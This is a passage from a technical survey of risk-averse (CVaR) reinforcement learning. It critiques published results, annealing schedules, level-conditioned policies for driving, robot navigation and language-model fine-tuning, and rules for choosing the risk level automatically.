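The published scores are also inconsistent. For the model trained at 0.9, the lowest 39 of 64 answers on IMDB average 0.69 (the score at 0.6), and the lowest 52 average 0.89 (the score at 0.8). The other 13 of those 52 would have to average 1.49, but a probability cannot exceed 1. If 0.69 is correct, the score at 0.8 can be at most 0.77, which is lower than the 0.79 from training at 0.1, so there is no trade-off. If 0.89 is correct, the score at 0.6 must be at least 0.85.

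Safe-RLHF has a similar problem. For the model trained at 0.1, the answers ranked 27th to 39th from the bottom would have to average 9.82, while the answers ranked 40th to 52nd, which are better, would have to average only 9.38. Averaging over prompts and seeds cannot cause this, so at least some of the scores must be wrong or come from different sets of answers.

Liu and colleagues also report results for larger models. On Safe-RLHF, all 20 scores for Pythia-2.8B, a model 40 times as large, are exactly 0.05 higher than those in the table, and the scores for Llama-3.1-8B are all 0.11 or 0.12 higher. Scores from separate training runs would not normally differ by a constant, so these results are not independent confirmation. The large gap at evaluation level 0.2 is what theory predicts, but its size needs replication, and it remains unproven that caution lowers performance on IMDB.

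### Choosing from the curve

Even when a sweep's scores are accurate, the designer must decide which trade-off to accept. In the hazard task of Yang and colleagues, lowering α from 0.5 to 0.1 reduces return by 0.62 and cuts time in hazardous areas by 3.6 steps in the worst tenth of episodes. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much damage each step in a hazard does, and the experiment contains no information about that.

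The sweep replaces the choice of a training level with the choice of an evaluation level. If the IMDB scores were correct, someone who cared about the worst fifth of reviews would choose the model trained at 0.1, and someone who cared about the worst four fifths would choose the one trained at 0.9. The sweep still helps, because the designer can read the reviews in each tail before deciding and can change the evaluation level without retraining.

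Sweeps can take a lot of computing time. Training Pythia-70M at a fixed level takes about 1.3 hours per 1,000 updates on one graphics card, so a sweep of five levels with five seeds each, at 10,000 updates per run, would take about 325 hours. This encourages designers to use few seeds and levels. None of the sweeps of trained agents described here went below α = 0.1, although the training failures in the previous section mostly occurred at 0.1 or below.

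A sweep also cannot measure tails that are too rare to appear in the test episodes. Policy A from the section on rare disasters returns 10 in a good episode and −1000 in a disaster, while policy B always returns 8. If A has a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster in each episode, 300 test episodes have a 74% chance of containing none. A would then appear to have a mean and a CVaR of 10, and the designer would drop B as dominated.

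Yet 300 episodes without a disaster are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a disaster probability of up to 1%. At that probability, A's mean would be −0.1, and A would be far worse than B. Confirming that the probability is below 1 in 10,100, the limit for preferring A at α = 0.05, would take about 30,000 episodes without a disaster. When that much testing is impossible, a designer should keep a policy that appears dominated if it avoids a known hazard that never occurred in the tests.

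## Lowering the level gradually during training

Training at a small α from the first update can leave the agent with nothing to learn from, as happened in the Guarded Maze. Annealing instead starts training at α = 1 and gradually lowers the level to the chosen target, which stays fixed.

### Why a high starting level helps

The CVaR policy gradient vanishes when a tail barrier is wider than the current level α. No barrier can be wider than α = 1, so at that level the update is nonzero unless all returns are equal.

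In the earlier batch of 400 episodes, 100 time out and return 0, so every weight is zero at α = 0.05. If the other 300 returns are spread evenly between 5 and 15, VaR at α = 1 is the highest return, 15. A timeout then has a weight of −15, a success that returned 5 has −10, and the best success has 0, so the update makes timeouts less probable and good episodes more probable. At α = 0.5, VaR is about 8.3, so timeouts have a weight of about −8.3 and the update no longer uses the best 200 episodes.

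The level can safely fall only as fast as improvements in the policy shrink the barrier. If a quarter of episodes still time out when the level drops below 0.25, the updates soon vanish again.

### Earlier schedules

*EPOpt* (2016) draws a new simulated environment for each episode and trains on the worst episodes. It uses the full batch for the first few iterations, because dropping good episodes early might restrict the exploration needed to find them, and then switches straight to the target level. This helps only if the policy has found the right strategy before the switch, and in the Guarded Maze risk-neutral training does not find it.

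Lyu and Amato (2018), in *Likelihood Quantile Networks for Coordinating Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, also change the attitude to risk during training, but they do it to help agents learn as a team. Each agent observes only its own actions, so a low return caused by a teammate's exploration can make a good action look bad. The agents therefore start out risk-seeking, giving more weight to high returns. As exploration fades, they become risk-neutral, which is where CVaR annealing starts.

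*RiskQ* (2023) tests a version of this schedule that continues into risk aversion. It compares actions by a single quantile of the return and lowers the quantile level from 0.8 to 0.1. In two simulated battle scenarios, adding the schedule made the paper's method perform slightly worse. The paper suggests that the agents may also need to coordinate their exploration. The experiment is weak evidence about annealing for CVaR because it used VaR and had no tail barrier.

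### The schedule in CeSoR

Greenberg and colleagues lower the level in a straight line. At step m of M, their CeSoR algorithm trains at

α′ = max(α, 1 − (1 − α) · m/(ρM))

The setting ρ, here 0.8, is the fraction of training after which the level reaches its target. In the Guarded Maze, with a target of α = 0.05 and M = 250 training steps, the level falls by 0.00475 per step until step 200.

| Step | Level α′ | Episodes in the tail of a batch of 400 |
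|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.76 | 305 |
| 100 | 0.53 | 210 |
| 150 | 0.29 | 115 |
| 190 | 0.10 | 39 |
| 200 to 250 | 0.05 | 20 |

A 25% barrier must be gone by about step 158, and a 10% barrier by step 189. The objective stays fixed for the last 50 steps, and the convergence proof relies on this. Greenberg and colleagues call the schedule a heuristic.

Lowering the level gradually also means that the agent trains for most of the run on an objective less cautious than the intended one. In the maze, for any level α of at least 0.2, the CVaR of the short route is roughly 10.4 − 6.4/α, where 10.4 is the return without a charge and 6.4/α is the average charge in the tail. If the long route always returned 2, the mean return of the finished CeSoR agent, the short route would score higher until the level fell to 0.76. On that assumption, the schedule favours the wrong route for about the first 50 steps.

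### Over-sampling dangerous conditions

CeSoR counters this side effect with a second component, a sampler that makes dangerous conditions more common in training. It uses the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly moves a probability distribution towards the conditions that produced the worst results. In the maze, the sampler controls the probability of a guard and the mean charge. Each training step works as follows:

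1. Draw the conditions for 80 episodes from the original distribution and for 320 from the sampler's current one.
2. Run the policy in all 400 episodes.
3. Select the episodes with the lowest returns. The cutoff is the VaR at the target α under the original conditions or the 20% quantile of the sampler's episodes, whichever is higher.
4. Set the new guard probability and mean charge to weighted averages over the selected episodes.

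Using the 20% quantile prevents the sampler's next adjustment from depending on only a handful of episodes. The 80 ordinary episodes still cover every kind of condition, in case the agent's weaknesses change.

The policy update corrects for the altered conditions by importance sampling, which weights each episode by its original probability divided by its probability under the sampler. If the sampler raised the guard probability from 0.2 to 0.6 and the mean charge from 32 to 96, an episode without a guard would have a weight of 0.8/0.4 = 2, and an episode with a guard and a charge of 150 would have a weight of 0.044.

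The sampler works without information about what its parameters mean, but someone must be able to control them during training. A simulator usually allows this. Greenberg and colleagues also give the example of a self-driving programme that can choose the hours at which it collects data. An agent that learns from a fixed dataset, or in a setting where nobody controls the hazards, cannot use the sampler in this form.

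In the maze, the sampler first raised the charges. Once the agent avoided the short route, the guard no longer affected its returns, and the conditions drifted back to their original values. In the driving task, the sampler made the leading car turn and brake hard more often, until the average return in training was close to the CVaR at α = 0.01 under normal conditions.

The server task was harder because the sampler could change only how often demand peaks occurred. To make one peak likely, it had to allow several in the same hour. Greenberg and colleagues tried replacing the 20% quantile with values between 5% and 30%. Results in the maze and driving tasks barely changed, but at 30% the sampler failed in the server task.

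### What each component contributes

To separate the two components, Greenberg and colleagues trained agents with only one of them.

| Agent | Gradual level | Sampler | Result in the Guarded Maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR policy gradient | no | no | never reaches the target |
| CeR | no | yes | remains blind to the long route |
| SoR | yes | no | learns the short route |
| CeSoR | yes | yes | learns the long route |

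With the sampler alone, the guard appears more often, but successful long-route episodes still never enter the tail. With the schedule alone (SoR), the agent can learn from those episodes, but it also learns to prefer the short route. By the time the level is low enough to penalise the short route, the agent no longer tries the long one and so cannot learn to take it. SoR had its best validation score early in training.

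Greenberg and colleagues argue that the combination works because the schedule exposes the learner to good strategies while the sampler preserves its aversion to risk. The correction weights complicate this explanation because exact weights would cancel the over-sampling on average, so the learner would still be maximising the ordinary mean at α′ = 1.

Two features may make up the difference. Frequent guards give a less noisy estimate of the charges on the short route. The lower limit of 1/5 on the weights also raises the weight of the episode with a charge of 150 from the correct 0.044 to 0.2. If this limit matters, some of the agent's caution comes from a setting meant for numerical stability.

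CeSoR also had a better mean and CVaR than both partial versions in the driving and server tasks. However, the published spread is across test episodes rather than repeated training runs, so it does not show how often each version would succeed with a new random seed.

### Annealing when deciding when to stop

Jeong and Hong's recent *CVaR Deep Optimal Stopping* tests annealing with more seeds. An agent holds an option on 20 to 200 assets and can exercise it on any of ten dates over three years. The payoff is the amount by which the highest asset price exceeds 100, discounted to the start, or zero if no price exceeds 100. All the assets start at the same price, which is 90, 100 or 110.

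The DIOS method trains for 6,000 updates, each using 20 price histories. The level is 1 for the first 1,500 updates, falls linearly to 0.2 over the next 3,000 and stays there for the last 1,500. Because the agent's choices do not affect prices, DIOS can also calculate what exercising on every other date would have paid. A history can therefore contribute to learning even if its actual payoff was above VaR.

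Jeong and Hong removed the schedule and trained at 0.2 from the start, with ten seeds per configuration. They count a run as collapsed if the agent exercises, on average, before half of the first interval has passed. The table shows five of the twelve configurations in which all assets are equally volatile.

| Assets | Starting price | CVaR at 0.2 with schedule | CVaR at 0.2 without | Collapsed runs without schedule |
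|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 29.96 | 29.57 | 0 of 10 |
| 20 | 110 | 41.97 | 10.00 | 10 of 10 |
| 50 | 110 | 60.39 | 60.02 | 0 of 10 |
| 100 | 100 | 59.84 | 47.68 | 2 of 10 |
| 200 | 100 | 73.26 | 58.55 | 2 of 10 |

Exercising at once is a tail barrier that covers every episode. If the starting price is 110, exercising at once always pays 10, so VaR is 10. DIOS penalises payoffs below VaR and treats all higher payoffs alike, so waiting can only look worse. If the starting price is 100, exercising at once pays nothing, and no payoff can be lower, so the update is zero. At level 1, VaR is the highest payoff in the batch, so the gains from waiting count as long as some episodes still wait.

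The schedule seems to prevent failures rather than improve successful runs. With 100 assets and a starting price of 100, two of the ten runs without the schedule collapsed. If those two earned nothing, the other eight averaged 59.6, almost the same as the 59.84 with the schedule.

Two of ten runs collapsed in every configuration with 100 or 200 assets, and the counts were the same when the assets had different volatilities. The configurations share the same ten seeds, so two unlucky seeds could account for much of this pattern, which makes it weaker evidence than the same result from independent seeds.

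Jeong and Hong point out a second difference between the runs with and without the schedule. Because of rounding in the software, DIOS used the third-lowest of 20 payoffs as VaR in the final phase with the schedule, but the fourth-lowest without it. This could explain part of the small differences between successful runs. Jeong and Hong's convergence theorem applies to training at a fixed level, and they leave open its extension to annealing.

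In the twelve configurations with equal volatility, Luo and Delage's quantile-gradient method avoided collapse in every run without annealing, training at a level of 0.2 throughout. Its average CVaR was only slightly lower than that of DIOS, but it took four to five times as long to train.

Annealing also does not remove the sampling error at the target level. At α = 0.1 and 0.05, rounding caused DIOS to use the worst of 20 payoffs as its VaR estimate in the final phase. Its average CVaR was higher than that of both the quantile gradient and the plain policy gradient in only one of twelve configurations at 0.1, and in eight at 0.05. When the VaR estimate was averaged over successive batches, DIOS outperformed both methods in all twelve configurations at both levels. With 20 assets, a starting price of 90 and α = 0.05, averaging raised CVaR from 7.5 to 12.1. The averaging also needed tuning,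 with a weight of 0.9 on the newest batch for one target level and 0.1 for the other.

### Fine-tuning language models

*Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) adapts the schedule of Greenberg and colleagues to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model with a learned score for its answers. The method, RA-RLHF, generates 128 answers per iteration, each to a different prompt, and keeps those with the lowest returns. The tail therefore contains difficult prompts as well as bad answers. Liu and colleagues instead compute the tail separately for each prompt.

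Chaudhary and colleagues train on all 128 answers for the first 30 iterations. They then reduce the number steadily until 95% of the way through training and hold it constant after that. When the model has to continue film reviews in a positive tone, the target is α = 0.4, so the batch shrinks to 52 answers between iterations 30 and 185 of 194. When it has to continue Wikipedia comments without toxicity, the target is α = 0.2, and the batch shrinks to 26 answers by iteration 274 of 288. Beforehand, they train the model on positive or non-toxic examples, which also makes good answers common from the start.

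RA-RLHF passes the selected answers to a standard training algorithm instead of weighting them by return minus VaR, so it only approximates the CVaR policy gradient.

On the film reviews with the most negative openings, the average sentiment score was −0.44 with RA-RLHF and −1.16 with ordinary RLHF, over three seeds each. The gap is about twice its standard error. On the most toxic openings of Wikipedia comments, the score for avoiding toxicity was 2.06 with RA-RLHF and 1.69 with ordinary RLHF, a much clearer difference. These results compare the whole method with risk-neutral training, not with a version that trains at the target level from the first iteration, so they do not show whether the schedule was necessary.

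Chaudhary and colleagues varied some of the settings on film reviews. Perplexity measures how unlikely a fixed set of positive reviews is under the model, and lower values are better.

| Iterations with the full batch | Target α | Reward | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 1.62 | 47.0 |
| 30 | 0.4 | 1.57 | 46.3 |
| 30 | 0.3 | 1.74 | 47.5 |
| 30 | 0.2 | 1.76 | 48.6 |

Shortening the initial phase from 30 iterations to one changed the reward by 0.05, while halving the target changed it by 0.19. Chaudhary and colleagues see a trade-off in which more aggressive risk aversion raises both reward and perplexity. They count a high ρ as more aggressive, but ρ is 0.95 in every row. The test is a poor guide to which target protects the tail best, because the differences in reward are small compared with the variation between seeds in their main film-review results, and the rewards are not limited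 to the most negative openings.

### The settings a schedule adds

A designer who lowers the level gradually has to choose the target, how long to train at level 1, how long to take to reach the target and how long to train there. Published schedules differ widely.

| | CeSoR, maze | DIOS | RA-RLHF, reviews | RA-RLHF, comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target α | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Share of training at level 1 | none | 25% | 15% | 10% |
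| Share while the level falls | 80% | 50% | 80% | 85% |
| Share at the target | 20% | 25% | 5% | 5% |
| Average level over training | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.62 |

Lowering the level slowly gives the policy more time to escape a barrier, but also more time to settle into risk-neutral behavior. The Guarded Maze has both problems, so the schedule needed the sampler there. A short final phase saves samples but leaves few updates to correct the risk-neutral behavior. RA-RLHF, for example, trains at its target level for about 10 iterations on film reviews.

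There is little direct evidence on how long the schedule should be. *Risk Perspective Exploration in Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2022) moves agents in simulated battles from a risk-seeking level to a chosen level. Scheduling sped up learning and improved final performance, but longer schedules did worse in the scenario where the paper varied their length. The paper attributes this to agents that kept exploring when they should have been settling on a policy.

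A designer could instead adapt the schedule to the barrier by measuring its width and keeping the level above it. Greenberg and colleagues leave adaptive schedules to future work. With this rule, the designer would know when the level can fall but would still have to choose where it stops, as with all of these schedules. An agent that reaches α = 0.05 without stalling may still be more or less cautious than its task requires.

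## Policies that take the level as an input

Annealing produces a policy for one level. If the finished agent is too cautious or not cautious enough, the designer has to train another policy. A level-conditioned policy takes α as an input alongside its observations. The designer trains it once across a range of levels, and the user can then change the level without retraining.

### How one policy learns many levels

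At the start of each training episode, the method draws a level at random, gives it to the policy as an input and keeps it fixed until the episode ends. It then updates the policy to raise CVaR at that level. Because the method trains one network on all the drawn levels, the policy can also act at levels not drawn in training, usually much as it does at nearby ones.

The critic, like the policy, needs the level α as an input. Tang, Zhang and Salakhutdinov (2019) explain in *Worst Cases Policy Gradients* why it is not enough to train an ordinary critic and pick cautious actions afterwards. The critic's estimates assume that the agent follows the policy it was trained on from the next step onwards. If that policy takes large risks, a single cautious action changes little, because later actions can undo its effect. A critic that receives α can estimate the returns of the policy the agent will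 actually follow at that level.

Drawing levels uniformly gives the smallest ones little training. If levels are drawn between 0.01 and 1, only about 4% fall below 0.05, or about 200 of 5,000 episodes. However, episodes at high levels let the network learn from successes, and some of that skill may carry over to small levels. This conjectured effect would resemble annealing, except that all the levels are trained in parallel.

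### Driving with an adjustable level

Tang and colleagues trained an agent to control a car's acceleration in simulations of turning left across traffic and merging onto a highway. Other drivers may yield, ignore the car or speed up. The agent receives −50 for a collision, 0 for an unfinished manoeuvre and between 10 and 60 for a completed one, with more for finishing sooner. Tang and colleagues first tried to make the agent safer by raising the collision penalty, for example to 1,000, but the resulting agents often did not attempt the manoeuvre.

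They then trained a conditioned policy for 5,000 episodes, with α between 0.01 and 1. They tested it in the training conditions and in six harder ones with faster or denser traffic, running 100 trials in each. The table shows the merging results. DDPG is the standard risk-neutral method they extended.

| Agent | Collisions, training conditions | Collisions, harder conditions | Completed merges, harder conditions |
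|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioned, α = 0.02 | 0% | 0–1% | 1–7% |
| Conditioned, α = 0.1 | 0% | 0–1% | 5–11% |
| Conditioned, α = 0.3 | 0% | 0–1% | 43–57% |
| Conditioned, α = 0.6 | 0% | 0–2% | 70–94% |
| Conditioned, α = 1 | 8% | 8–18% | 76–92% |
| DDPG | 0% | 1–5% | 95–99% |

Lowering the input makes the agent more cautious. In the left turn, it completed every trial without a collision at α = 0.02 and 0.1, even in the harder conditions, but collided in 15% to 26% of those trials at α = 1. In CARLA, a more detailed driving simulator in which the agent had not trained, it collided in 0% of left turns at α = 0.2, 24% at 0.5 and 42% at 1.

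The cautious settings did not keep the success rate high in merging, contrary to what Tang and colleagues write. At 0.02, the agent completed every merge in the training conditions but almost none in the harder ones. When traffic was up to 10 metres per second faster, it completed 2% of merges at 0.02 and 93% at 0.6, with no collisions at either setting. Unfinished merges return 0 and made up more than 2% of trials at both settings, so the CVaR at α = 0.02 is 0 for both. The extra caution therefore reduced the mean return without improving the tail, although 100 trials cannot rule out a collision rate of up to about 3% at either setting.

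The results at α = 1 are harder to interpret because the conditioned agent had more collisions and completed fewer merges than DDPG, which is also risk-neutral. The conditioned agent may have learned less well because it had to cover every level, or it may have accepted collisions in exchange for speed. With these rewards, an agent that finishes in 50 steps but collides in 15% of episodes earns 16.6 on average, almost the same as one that always finishes safely in 100 steps.

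The levels the agent trained on are also uncertain. Its critic estimates the mean and variance of the return and assumes a normal distribution, so CVaR is the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation. For α = 0.25 the correct multiple is 1.27, but the formula in the paper gives 0.65. That formula gives the CVaR at level Φ(α) instead of α, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. If the software used it, the setting of 0.02 was a level of about 0.51, and the setting of 1 was about 0.84. The settings would still be in the same order, but the agent would not have trained at very small levels or with a risk-neutral objective.

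Even with the right multiple, a normal distribution describes rare disasters poorly. Policy A from the section on rare disasters, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of returning −1000, has a mean of 8.99 and a standard deviation of 31.9. At α = 0.05, a normal distribution with those values has a CVaR of −57, while the true CVaR is −10.2. At α = 0.001, the normal distribution gives −98, while the true CVaR is −1000. An agent with this critic would be too cautious at the first level and far too bold at the second. Tang and colleagues suggest trying heavy-tailed or mixture distributions instead.

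### Robot navigation and other risk measures

A robot may need different levels in different places. *Risk-Conditioned Distributional Soft Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive Navigation* (Choi, Dance and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot that should be cautious enough not to scare pedestrians, though that much caution might keep it from entering a narrow passage. Training a separate policy for each environment would be slow and expensive.

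The robot has to pass a series of waypoints without hitting anything. It senses the distance to obstacles in 180 directions. The reward is 10 for reaching the last waypoint, −10 for a collision and −0.02 for each step, with further rewards for moving towards the next waypoint and driving straight. The policy and the critic both take the confidence level as an input. The critic estimates quantiles of the return, so it does not have to assume that the return is normally distributed.

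Choi and colleagues report that their agent was safer and performed better than other agents, both with and without distributional critics, and that it adapted to a wide range of settings without retraining. They present this as an answer to the claim, made in earlier work on robot navigation, that reinforcement learning methods do not let a robot's risk setting change during operation.

They also trained the agent with a second risk measure, which weights outcomes by a power law with a negative parameter, here called b. An outcome at quantile u receives a weight of (1 − b)(1 − u)^(−b), so for b = −1 the weight falls steadily from 2 for the worst outcome to 0 for the best. CVaR at α = 0.5 also gives the worst outcome a weight of 2, but it gives no weight to the better half of outcomes. The power law keeps some weight on good episodes, which could help where blindness to success is a problem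 for CVaR.

Yoo, Park and Woo extended the idea in *Risk-conditioned reinforcement learning* (2024). According to Liu and colleagues, Choi's agent trains on values of a risk measure's parameter drawn uniformly, while the later method trains a separate network to generate varied risk measures and learn a common representation of them. The user can then choose among many ways of weighting outcomes, not only among values of α. This gives more control but makes the choice harder, because the user has to specify a set of weights instead of one number.

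### Training a language model for many levels

Liu and colleagues apply conditioning to language models. Their objective is the average, over levels α and prompts x, of

CVaR_α(G(x, Y; α))

Here Y is an answer the model gives to prompt x at level α, and G is the learned score minus the penalty for departing from the original model. The level α is drawn from the values 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9.

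Every combination of prompt and level has its own VaR, and estimating each one separately would take many answers. Liu and colleagues therefore train a small threshold network, η(x, α), to predict it from the prompt and the level. Each answer then contributes the quantity inside the variational formula:

η(x, α) − (1/α) · max(η(x, α) − G, 0)

In each update, the method draws eight prompts, assigns a level α to each and generates 32 answers per prompt. The network raises its threshold for a prompt if fewer than a fraction α of the answers score at or below it, and lowers the threshold if more do. At α = 0.1, that fraction is 3.2 answers, so the threshold rises slightly if three answers score at or below it and falls if four do. The language model trains on the same answers, with a penalty for each answer below the threshold in proportion to how far below it the answer scores.

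Liu and colleagues compare three ways of giving α to the language model:

- **Prompt.** A sentence before the user's text states the level and asks the model to minimise the average safety cost among, for example, the worst 20% of possible responses. Training then teaches the model to follow it.
- **Output layer.** The method adds five sets of small corrections to the layer that scores each possible next word. A gating network turns α into five weights that add up to 1, and the model applies the weighted sum of the corrections.
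- **Attention parameters.** The same kind of correction goes into the attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the text. The level can therefore influence the model's processing before it scores the next word.

In the second and third versions, the original model is frozen and training updates only the corrections and the gating network. Both controlled risk better than the prompt version. The attention version did slightly better than the output-layer version and added parameters equal to about 1% of the model's size, compared with 3%, so Liu and colleagues used it for their other tests.

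For Pythia-70M, 10,000 updates of the attention version take about 14 hours, while training five separate models takes about 65 hours. Conditioning also reduces the compute needed for a sweep, since the designer can evaluate one model at many settings.

### Comparison with separately trained models

Liu and colleagues tested the conditioned model at levels 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, which were not used in its training. Each score in the table is the CVaR at the level in the column heading, with the conditioned model set to that level. Each separate model was trained at the level of its column with RA-RLHF, the annealing method from the previous section. Output mixing averages the next-word scores of the two separate models trained at the nearest levels on the original grid.

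| Model | Safe-RLHF, 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | IMDB, 0.2 | IMDB, 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | −2.83 | −2.66 | −2.60 | −2.38 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Prompting alone, no training | 0.98 | 1.17 | 1.46 | 1.63 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Output mixing | 7.20 | 8.08 | 8.45 | 8.54 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| Conditioned model | 8.54 | 8.71 | 9.08 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| Separate model for each level | 8.58 | 8.73 | 9.10 | 9.21 | 0.68 | 0.91 |

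The conditioned model never trained at level 0.2, but on Safe-RLHF it scores 8.54 at that level, compared with 8.58 for the separate model. The gap is less than half its standard error, so the two models do about equally well. Prompting alone improves on the original model but scores only 0.98.

A second language model, used to judge safety, ranked the methods similarly. It preferred the separate models to the conditioned one in 52% to 56% of Safe-RLHF comparisons, and preferred prompting alone in at most about 1%.

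These figures may understate how much performance the model loses by covering all levels at once, because it was compared with models trained by a different method, RA-RLHF. When Liu and colleagues trained separate models with their own method, those models usually beat the RA-RLHF ones, and the conditioned model performed slightly worse than both.

Output mixing does worse because it can only recombine what the two models already do. Suppose one model gives a very safe answer 98% of the time, the other gives an unsafe answer 98% of the time, and each gives a balanced answer 1% of the time. Averaging their logits equally gives the balanced answer only about 5% of the time, whereas a conditioned model can learn to give it often at intermediate levels.

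The single model trained at 0.1 in the earlier sweep is a stronger baseline for the conditioned model. On Safe-RLHF, the conditioned model leads it by only 0.06 at level 0.2 and 0.05 at 0.8, again within the noise. On IMDB at 0.8, the lead is 0.11, but the variation between seeds is also larger. In these tests, training once at 0.1 and never adjusting the level would have caused little detectable loss.

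An adjustable level is useful only if a larger α improves something. Liu and colleagues suggest that a larger α could make answers more helpful or varied in casual conversation and creative writing. The Safe-RLHF score measures only harmlessness, so it gives no reason to choose a larger α.

The model responds to α, since its worst answers became more harmful as α rose in the sweep at a fixed evaluation level. Another test varied the number of correction sets. With one set, the gating weight is always 1, so the model cannot respond to α, and its Safe-RLHF score at 0.2 falls from 8.54 to 7.34. Part of the drop may come from having a fifth as many trainable parameters. Increasing the number of sets from 5 to 16 improved the average score by only 0.4%, and 32 sets did slightly worse than 5.

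### What the error bound covers

Liu and colleagues also prove a bound on how far the conditioned model can fall short at levels between the trained ones. At any level within the trained range, its CVaR is at most

ε + 2Lh

below the best that the same kind of model could achieve. The first term, ε, is the largest shortfall at the trained levels. The gap between neighbouring trained levels is h, which is 0.2 here, and L limits how quickly CVaR can change with α.

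The proof compares an untrained level with a nearby trained one. Between the two levels, the best achievable CVaR changes by at most Lh, and so does the model's own CVaR. The model is at most ε below the best at the trained level, so it is at most ε + 2Lh below the best at the untrained level. The nearest trained level is at most h/2 away, so the same argument would give the tighter bound ε + Lh.

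This argument applies only between two trained levels, so it does not cover α = 0.05 when the lowest trained level is 0.1. Extending the range downwards weakens the bound, because L is inversely proportional to the smallest level in the range.

Even within the range, the bound is too loose to guarantee anything for this grid. The IMDB score lies between 0 and 1, so with a smallest level of 0.1, L is at least 10 and 2Lh is at least 4. Reducing that term to 0.1 would take at least 161 evenly spaced levels between 0.1 and 0.9. ε is also unknown, because the convergence theorem shows only that training approaches a point where small changes no longer help, which may not be the best policy. The evidence that the model works at untrained levels therefore comes from the experiment.

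### No single policy for every running level

Chow and colleagues proposed a different kind of conditioning, in which the policy sees the current state and a running level for the rest of the episode. After each step, they update this level using the adversary's multiplier. They hoped that one such policy could be optimal for every starting level, but the approach has a limit that no amount of training can remove.

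Godbout and Durand prove that this is impossible in general, using a small example from Hau and colleagues (2023). The first step leads with equal probability to state P, where the agent chooses among three actions, or to state Q, where it has no choice. The table follows three starting levels to state P.

| Starting level | Multiplier on the move to P | Running level at P | Best action at P |
|---|---|---|---|
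| 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 | second |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | third |
| 0.75 | 2/3 | 0.5 | first |

In all three cases, the policy's input is state P and a running level of 0.5, so it has to choose the same action. But each starting level requires a different action, so the choice will be wrong for at least two of them.

A running level of 0.5 means that half of the episodes passing through P belong to the tail, but it does not give the VaR, the return at the edge of the tail, which the agent needs to choose its action. By the variational formula, once the VaR is fixed, the best action at P depends only on the VaR and the rewards so far. Since the best actions differ, the VaRs must differ too.

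Godbout and Durand show that the method can overestimate the static CVaR of such a policy but never underestimates it. In the example, the method picks the second action for a starting level of 0.5, although the third is better. A designer can check for overestimation by running the finished policy and computing CVaR from the returns.

The theorem rules out a single deterministic policy that takes only the state and the running level as input and is optimal for every starting level, but not a policy that also receives the starting level throughout the episode. In the example, that policy would receive 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 at P and could choose a different action for each. In longer problems it may also need the rewards so far. Godbout and Durand advise training a separate policy for each target level, but their proof does not require this if the policy receives the starting level and enough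 of the history.

Liu and colleagues' model is of this second kind. It receives a fixed α for the whole answer and conditions on the prompt and everything it has generated so far, so the theorem does not apply to it. Tang and Choi's agents also receive a fixed level, but they maximise the time-inconsistent fixed CVaR that Gagne and Dayan describe. Setting their level to 0.1 therefore does not guarantee the best average over the worst 10% of complete episodes.

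### Who may change the level

When α is an input, whoever controls it can make the agent less cautious as well as more so. Liu and colleagues describe this as the main ethical risk of their method. They recommend that the operator limit the range of levels through safety policies, access control and monitoring. For medical, legal and emergency uses, they also recommend restricting users to a validated range, logging every choice of level, and keeping external safety filters and human oversight.

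How the model receives α affects how easily an operator can enforce limits on α. In the prompt version, α is ordinary text, so a user might override it by typing a different value. The output-layer and attention versions take α as a separate number, which the operator's software can set or restrict before the model runs.

The validated range needs a lower limit as well as an upper one. Tang's driving agent hardly ever merged at a level of 0.02 in faster traffic, and a car that waits indefinitely on a ramp may create risks that its reward function does not include. Testing only in the training conditions would not reveal this, because the agent completed every merge there. Each level that users can select therefore needs testing in the conditions where they will use it, and levels below the smallest one used in training should stay unavailable unless separate tests support them.

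## Choosing the level automatically during operation

A level-conditioned policy still needs a value for α, and several methods set it automatically from a signal such as how unfamiliar a state is or how much reward a robot has earned. They differ in what the signal measures and in what the chosen level is meant to achieve, and a rule can raise the average return without reducing harm.

### Caution in unfamiliar states

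Schubert and colleagues automatically lower α in states that the agent has rarely visited. A predictor network learns to reproduce the output of a target network with fixed random weights in the states the agent visits. The prediction error is small in familiar states and large in new ones. They divide the error by its running average to get u, then set α = exp(−u). A state with no error gets α = 1, one with an average error gets 0.37, and one with three times the average gets 0.05.

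The reasoning is that falls lower the reward, so the agent learns to avoid them, and the states around a fall stay unfamiliar. The rule therefore uses unfamiliarity as a proxy for danger, which sometimes works poorly. For example, an agent that has often crossed a guarded zone is familiar with it, so the rule would set α close to 1 there. The rule is most cautious in new states, but the critic has the least data there for estimating the tail.

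The main evidence comes from the Ant and Hopper robots with varying mass and friction, where the ranking of the fixed levels reversed between the two tasks. On Ant, the rule's final mean return was at least 14% higher than any other agent's, and the agent fixed at 0.75 reached only about 60% of the rule's return. On Hopper, the rule did about as well as 0.75, slightly better than 0.5 and the risk-neutral agent, and clearly better than 0.25. It also learned three times as fast as the risk-neutral agent. The rule did well on both robots and none of the three fixed levels did, but each result comes from only five runs.

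The rule can also hold back learning. When Schubert and colleagues kept Ant's mass and friction constant, some runs did much worse than others, and the worse runs had a lower α. A cautious agent explores less, so more states stay unfamiliar and α stays low.

The designer now has to choose the formula that turns u into α, instead of α itself. Schubert and colleagues tried two alternative formulas. On Hopper the choice of formula made little difference, but on Ant with varying dynamics, performance hardly improved after the first 200,000 steps with either alternative.

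| Normalised error u | exp(−u) | 1 − u | 1 − u² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.14 | −1 | −3 |

The linear formula is at least as cautious as the exponential formula everywhere, because 1 − u is never higher than exp(−u), although Schubert and colleagues describe the exponential formula as more sensitive to small errors. Once the error reaches its average, both alternatives to the exponential formula give 0 or less, which is not a valid level. They may have failed because they were too cautious.

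### Spread in the predicted returns

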